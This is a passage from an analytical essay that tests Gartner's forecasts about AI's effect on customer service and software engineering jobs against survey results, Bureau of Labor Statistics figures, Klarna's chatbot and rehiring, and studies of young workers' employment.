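| March 2025 | 163 | They plan to retain human representatives | 95% | June 2025 |
| September–October 2025 | 321 | They have reduced staffing because of AI | 20% | December 2025 |
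| September–October 2025 | 321 | Staffing is stable while they handle more customers | 55% | December 2025 |
| September–October 2025 | 321 | They have made or plan AI-driven frontline layoffs through March 2027 | 31% | April 2026 |
| September–October 2025 | 321 | They are reducing frontline staff through attrition | 63% | April 2026 |

We can learn very little from the 95% figure, because a leader who meant to keep ten representatives out of a thousand could truthfully have said yes. Gartner said leaders would retain people "to strategically define AI's role", and Fisher wondered what would happen to those people once their employers had defined it.

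Gartner's press releases put AI-driven cuts at 20% in December and 31% in April, but the difference doesn't show that cuts rose. Gartner (2025) and Gartner (2026) evidently drew on the same survey of 321 leaders, and the higher figure includes layoffs that were still only planned. The figures therefore don't establish a trend that could support or undermine the forecasts. A new survey with the same questions would make it possible to measure one.

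If all the percentages refer to the full sample, at least 43% of leaders were reducing staff through attrition (not replacing people who leave) without reporting a reduction due to AI. At least 18% were doing so while describing their staffing as stable. Some may have been talking about plans, or may not think of an unfilled vacancy as a cut. But Gartner itself presented attrition as a way of managing AI's effects, so its December headline, "Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction", probably understates the job losses.

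Attrition can shrink this occupation quickly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* projects 289,500 openings a year, equal to about 11% of the jobs, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. At that rate, an employer that stopped replacing these workers would lose about a fifth of its representatives in two years without laying anyone off. AI may speed this up. Gartner reported in 2023 that representatives who were very worried about technology replacing them were 84% more likely to be looking for another job.

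The people who stay often get different work. In the 2025 survey, 85% of leaders were adding tasks to frontline roles and 75% were moving representatives into new ones, while 42% of organisations were hiring specialists such as conversational AI designers. Gartner presents the expanded roles as higher-value work, but they may also be more tiring. Ed Creasey of the software company Calabrio, who used to work in contact centres, told Fisher's publication that he had loved handling a change of address because it was "like a little break".

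### The official count

Employment statistics are a better test than the surveys because they include jobs lost through attrition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the United States had 2,858,710 customer service representatives in May 2023. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) estimates that there were 2,595,750 in May 2025, a fall of about 263,000, or 9%, in two years.

The actual fall may have been larger, because the Bureau bases each estimate on three years of responses. The May 2025 figure still includes staffing data from as far back as November 2022. The figures also do not separate AI's effect from that of offshoring, weaker business or ordinary self-service websites.

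Even if AI caused the whole 9% decline, that is less than half of the minimum Gartner predicted in 2023. To reach a 20% reduction by May 2026, the United States would have had to lose another 309,000 representatives in one year, more than it lost in the previous two years combined. The Bureau has not yet published its May 2026 estimate, and Gartner's forecast was for the world, where the decline could be faster or slower. Still, the 2023 forecast looks wrong. Employment fell, as Gartner predicted, but much more slowly.

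The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection, by contrast, seems too cautious, unless the recent fall in employment was mostly a correction after the pandemic or had some other cause that won't recur. The Bureau expects employment to fall by 141,800, or 5%, between 2025 and 2035 as automated systems take on more tasks. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* ranks this third among all American occupations, behind cashiers and general office clerks. Yet the occupation lost nearly twice that many jobs in the two years to May 2025. Gartner's rival Forrester also found, in *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*, that job postings were already declining, and expected the decline to continue.

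### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, is a well-known example of an employer that changed its mind about replacing staff with AI. In 2024 it introduced a customer service chatbot that Klarna said handled 2.3 million conversations in the first month, or two thirds of all inquiries. According to Outsource Accelerator, Klarna needed about 3,000 outsourced representatives before the chatbot and a little over 2,000 afterwards. The lost work was at its contractors, and Klarna said that its own employees faced no layoffs as a result.

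Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024) reported that Klarna's own headcount had also fallen 22% in a year, to 3,500, mostly through attrition. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, said AI was doing the work of hundreds of staff.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski announced that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again, so that customers could always reach a human. Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna had so far recruited only two, both freelancers, in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". He still expected Klarna's workforce to fall from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that he hoped the flexible workers would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced representatives Klarna still used.

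More recent accounts are second-hand but describe the same arrangement. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna was saying its assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time representatives. AInauten's *Gig workers are endlessly exploited*, a summary of a Guardian article, describes the work returning to people as closer to gig work than to stable full-time jobs. Klarna started hiring people again, but there is no sign that it restored the jobs it had cut.

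### Forecasts that could fail

Klarna would still count as a success for Gartner's February forecast, because it attributed staff reductions to AI and then hired people to do similar work. Gartner set no minimum number of hires and allowed for different job titles, so almost any later recruitment would qualify. Most large companies hire some people for customer service in any two-year period. It would be surprising if fewer than half of those that made cuts did so, which makes the forecast very unlikely to fail.

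The Fortune 500 forecast is precise enough that a single company could prove it wrong, but only by dismissing all its customer service representatives, which is obviously unlikely. The forecast would still hold if every company on the list cut its service staff by 90%.

Gartner could test the June 2025 forecast properly by asking organisations that had planned large cuts what they did. It would need to decide how to count an employer that cancelled its layoffs but reached the same headcount through attrition. The 80% forecast also needs a clearer definition, because Gartner has not said publicly which issues are common. The accompanying forecast of a 30% fall in operating costs is more definite, and companies' accounts could show it to be false.

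The forecast that employers will rehire 30% of the people they replaced is the riskiest of Gartner's later forecasts, at least as Gartner worded it. Many of those people will have found other work by 2029, and employers may prefer to hire someone new. But Gartner's October headline added the condition "if Organisations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning". If the share turns out to be 10%, Gartner can say that employers took its advice. Many organisations do have room to improve, since Gartner surveyed 297 heads of human resources in July 2026 and judged that only 19% of organisations had effective workforce planning.

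Rehiring also complicates Gartner's forecast that AI will create 10.6 million jobs and eliminate 8.9 million by 2030, a net gain of 1.7 million. Gartner has not said whether a job that an employer cuts and later restores counts as one that AI creates. If it does, part of the forecast gain comes from employers reversing their own layoffs. If employers laid off people from all 8.9 million jobs and later rehired 30% of them, they would rehire about 2.7 million people, though the real number would be lower because some of those jobs will disappear through attrition.

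## Software engineering and retraining

Gartner forecast that most software engineers would need new skills because of AI and that employers might want more of them, whereas it expected AI to shrink customer service teams. In October 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that generative AI would create new roles in software engineering and operations, "requiring 80% of the engineering workforce to upskill" through 2027. Philip Walsh, the analyst who presented the forecast, was responding to speculation that AI would replace engineers entirely. The client report was titled *AI Will Not Replace Software Engineers (and May, in Fact, Require More)*.

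### Three stages without dates

Gartner described three stages but gave no year for any of them. In the short term, AI tools would make developers modestly more productive at work they already did, with the largest gains for senior developers in well-run organisations. In the medium term, AI agents would take over whole tasks and AI would write most code, while engineers steered the agents. In the long term, companies would want so much software with AI built into it that they would need even more skilled engineers. Gartner called the new specialists "AI engineers" and said they would combine software engineering, data science and machine learning.

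The release has survey data only on AI engineers. Gartner surveyed 300 American and British organisations in the last quarter of 2023, and 56% of software engineering leaders rated AI or machine learning engineer as the most in-demand role for 2024. They also rated applying AI to applications as their biggest skills gap. This is decent evidence that employers were short of such people, but not that they would need more engineers overall, since a company can hire ten machine learning specialists and let twenty other developers go. The results also suggest that the demand Gartner placed in the long term already existed in 2023, which doesn't quite fit its timetable. The survey doesn't provide a basis for the 80% figure.

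### What would count as requiring upskilling?

Gartner's forecast that 80% of software engineers would need to upskill could cover only those who would lose their jobs or fall behind without retraining, or anyone who has to learn a new tool. Gartner (2025) also predicted that 90% of enterprise software engineers would use AI code assistants by 2028, up from less than 14% in early 2024. If learning to use an assistant counts as upskilling, the 80% figure is little more than a forecast of adoption and could hardly be wrong.

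Gartner also did not estimate how many engineers would have needed new skills by 2027 without generative AI. Many would have, because developers must keep up with new tools and languages throughout their careers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

Gartner forecast that engineers would need training, so training records would not show whether the forecast was right. Even if half of all engineers never retrain, Gartner could still say that they needed to.

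Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 a little over 47% of software development postings on the job site Indeed mentioned AI. That is well short of the forecast 80%, with twenty months of the period left. Job adverts are only a partial test, though, because an employer may take AI skills for granted and leave them out, or mention AI only because it sells an AI product.

Gartner could run a better test by asking engineers whether their jobs now require either of the two skills it named as essential. These are prompt engineering, or writing good instructions for an AI model, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model along with a question. I would be surprised if 80% needed the second skill, since an engineer who has an agent repair a payroll system has little reason to build a retrieval system. Gartner's 2025 prediction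 that at least 55% of software engineering teams would be building features based on large language models by 2027 is much easier to check.

### Agents arrived early

The medium-term stage came sooner than Gartner's wording implied, at least at the companies furthest ahead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appeared less than five months after the forecast. By September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a single engineer supervised Claude as it ported Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days.

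The stage of "modest" productivity gains was correspondingly short. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but even a small fraction of that increase would be more than a modest gain. In October 2025, Gartner was still telling chief information officers that AI agents were not yet ready.

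Neither example is typical. Anthropic makes the model, so its engineers have strong reasons to use it, and a port suits an agent because the old program shows what the new one should do. Gartner's forecast covered all employers, and most will take longer. Gartner's description of the work has held up well, though. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

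### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI can write most of the code, employers may need fewer people to learn to code. The 19% shortfall in young workers' employment mentioned earlier comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then compared employment by age.

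Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the most exposed groups 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study found no widespread job loss across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

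The 19% compares young workers with other young workers. It is not an estimate of how many jobs AI removed, and the gap varies a good deal with the method and the data. These are the study's estimates for the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth:

| Data on workers aged 22–25 | Period | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls | November 2022–June 2026 | −18 points |
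| ADP payrolls, adjusting for education | November 2022–June 2026 | −9 points |
| ADP payrolls, adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work | November 2022–June 2026 | −8 points |
| ADP payrolls | 2022–2024 | −13 points |
| Census Bureau's American Community Survey | 2022–2024 | −2 points |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it is hard to know whether the adjustment is right. The adjustment corrects a distortion if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI is especially good at the formal knowledge that universities teach.

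The Census comparison is more troubling because a two-point gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree: the gap is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. Based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' breakdown, about half of American software developers work in those sectors. The payroll result is therefore more believable for office work like software than for the economy as a whole.

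Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that exposed occupations were already declining before the AI blamed for harming them was widely used. The Stanford data show this too. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. Frank and colleagues therefore have a good case against blaming AI for the whole decline, but the end of the boom does not explain why the gap kept widening for more than three years afterwards.

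Remote work is another possible explanation, because junior staff may be harder to train at a distance. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) used online profiles and job postings and found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson's team applied a similar method to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement seems to come from the different data used, and nobody has resolved it.

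The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. This is compatible with employment problems among young workers, who make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample. AI is probably one cause of these problems, but how much it contributes is unknown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that no single study, including theirs, is definitive.

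### Programmers, developers and vacancies

In November 2026 Gartner forecast that the technology sector would supply most of AI's net new jobs. Martins reports that traditional "computer programmer" positions are declining while demand for software and AI engineers surges. In American statistics, programmers and software developers are separate occupations. Developers decide what a program should do and design it, and programmers turn designs into code, although many developers also write code.

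| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | +10% |
| Computer programmers | −9.6% | −7.3% |

The earlier projections and the new one for developers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Wagedex reproduces the Bureau's new figure for programmers. The projections point in the same direction as Gartner's statement. But the Bureau was already projecting the decline in programmers two years ago, and it has since cut its growth forecast for developers almost in half. Ten per cent growth over a decade would add about 17,000 developers a year to an occupation of 1.7 million, too few to call a surge.

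Another limitation of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures is that they assume technology will progress at historical rates. The Bureau warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster, and software is one of the occupations where this matters most.

Indeed's research group, Hiring Lab, found that US postings for software developers rose almost 15% between the launch of Claude Code in February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings overall fell by 7%. Developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, which implies that they were about 37% below it in February 2025. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, with some jobs counted in both groups.

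This supports Gartner's claim about AI engineers and fits the 2024 forecast that senior developers would benefit most from the tools, but it is less encouraging for beginners. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall in young developers' employment alongside the 15% rise in listings. Both can be true because listings are openings rather than hires, and most of the new ones are for people with experience.

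The recovery may also have ended. On the day Gartner published its November forecast, Rachitsky (2026) reported in *State of the tech job market* that demand for engineers had stalled. Rachitsky's data on openings cover over 9,000 technology companies worldwide, whereas Indeed's cover American employers of all kinds, so both could be right. Rachitsky also found that technology companies were hiring fast, but mostly outside software. If that continues, Gartner could be right about the total number of jobs in the sector but wrong about who gets them.

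### 32 million jobs a year, or 80 million?

Gartner expects far more jobs to change than to disappear. In November 2025, it forecast that from 2028–2029 employers would have to "reconfigure, redesign, splinter and fuse" over 32 million jobs each year. In the same release, Helen Poitevin said that each day 150,000 jobs would evolve through upskilling and 70,000 more would need redesigning. The daily figures do not add up to the yearly one, whether one counts every day or only about 250 working days.

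| Gartner's figure | Over 365 days | Over 250 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 a day upskilled | 54.8 million | 37.5 million |
| 70,000 a day redesigned | 25.6 million | 17.5 million |
| Both together | 80.3 million | 55.0 million |
| Stated yearly total | over 32 million | over 32 million |

The figures don't match even if the 32 million covers only redesigned jobs, because 70,000 a day is too few to reach that total in a year. Poitevin and colleagues also describe the 32 million as jobs "requiring upskilling or refactoring", which includes both upskilled and redesigned jobs. In Poitevin's interview with ITPro, the daily figures refer to people instead of jobs, and at least the 70,000 applies "over the next few years". If the daily figures describe the years before 2028, the pace of change would have to fall by more than 40% just as Gartner's "jobs chaos" began, even counting only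 working days.

The daily figures fit Gartner's later work better. At 220,000 a day, the total for the five years from 2026 to 2030 would be about 400 million, close to the 435.5 million workers Gartner now says must adapt by 2030. The 32 million figure, which made the headlines, looks inconsistent with both. It is about 1.5% of the world's workers, so "chaos" seems too strong a word.

In July 2025, Gartner asked over 700 CIOs how their IT departments would work in 2030. They expected people working without AI to do none of the work, people working with AI to do 75%, and AI alone to do 25%. Gartner's headline was "Survey Finds All IT Work Will Involve AI by 2030", but the survey only measured what CIOs expect, and CIOs hear a great deal about AI from vendors and from Gartner.

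The answers also don't show how the number of jobs will change. If AI alone does a quarter of the work, the total amount of work has to grow by a third for people to have as much to do as before, and by more if AI also makes them faster. Returns on AI so far are little guide to whether that will happen. In a separate Gartner survey of 506 technology leaders in May 2025, 72% of CIOs said their organisations were breaking even or losing money on AI.

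### Who will learn the work?

Retraining assumes that people have skills to build on. At the same conference, Gartner warned of skills atrophy, in which workers rely on AI so much that they lose abilities. It advised employers to test staff periodically on critical skills. In a May 2026 Gartner release, the company's Kaelyn Lowmaster said employees can use AI to meet their current goals "without developing the depth of expertise required for more complex roles."

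Atrophy affects people who once had the skill, while Lowmaster was describing people who may never acquire it. A senior engineer who stops writing code can still recognise a bad design for some years, but a junior engineer who has only ever approved an agent's work may not know what to look for. Both risks are plausible, but Gartner's releases contain no measurements of either.

There is some evidence that employers are cutting back on the entry-level hiring through which people usually start their careers. In late 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 110 heads of human resources, and 22% said that at least one business leader in their organisation had stopped hiring for entry-level roles because of AI. That is about 24 organisations, and in a large company one such leader may account for very few vacancies. Still, the finding agrees with the Stanford evidence that young workers are losing out through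 reduced hiring.

Gartner now tells human resources chiefs to redesign these roles rather than cut them, so that beginners take on harder work earlier, with guidance and protection against costly mistakes. It warns that companies without junior staff will have to pay a premium to hire experienced people from outside. This advice is sensible but conflicts with Gartner's earlier advice to CIOs to restrain hiring for simple work, which is often entry-level work. Restraining that hiring becomes a bigger problem if demand for skilled engineers grows as Gartner forecasts, because a single company can recruit senior engineers from a competitor, but the industry as a whole has to train them.

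### How much training employers provide

Gartner's forecasts imply a large training effort, but the available figures for 2026 mostly concern plans to train rather than actual courses. HR Dive's *This week in 5 numbers* reports that in its 2026 survey of human resources staff, the share naming employee training as their organisation's top priority rose by four percentage points. It also cites a finding by the recruitment company Randstad that entry-level workers with verified AI certificates earn 25% more. That gives workers a reason to train themselves, though people who obtain certificates may differ from their peers in other ways.

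Woollacott (2026), in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*, describes Gartner research on businesses with at least $250 million in annual revenue. The research found that 54% planned to fund AI through cost-cutting and reductions in sales and administrative staff, and 41% planned to cut their overall workforce. Nauman Abbasi, a Gartner analyst, complained that many finance chiefs treat AI as a way to cut costs when they should treat it as a "capability-building investment". These plans don't show that training is falling, because an employer can cut staff and still train those who remain. The figures also don't measure how many employees received AI training, how long it lasted, or whether they could do anything new afterwards.
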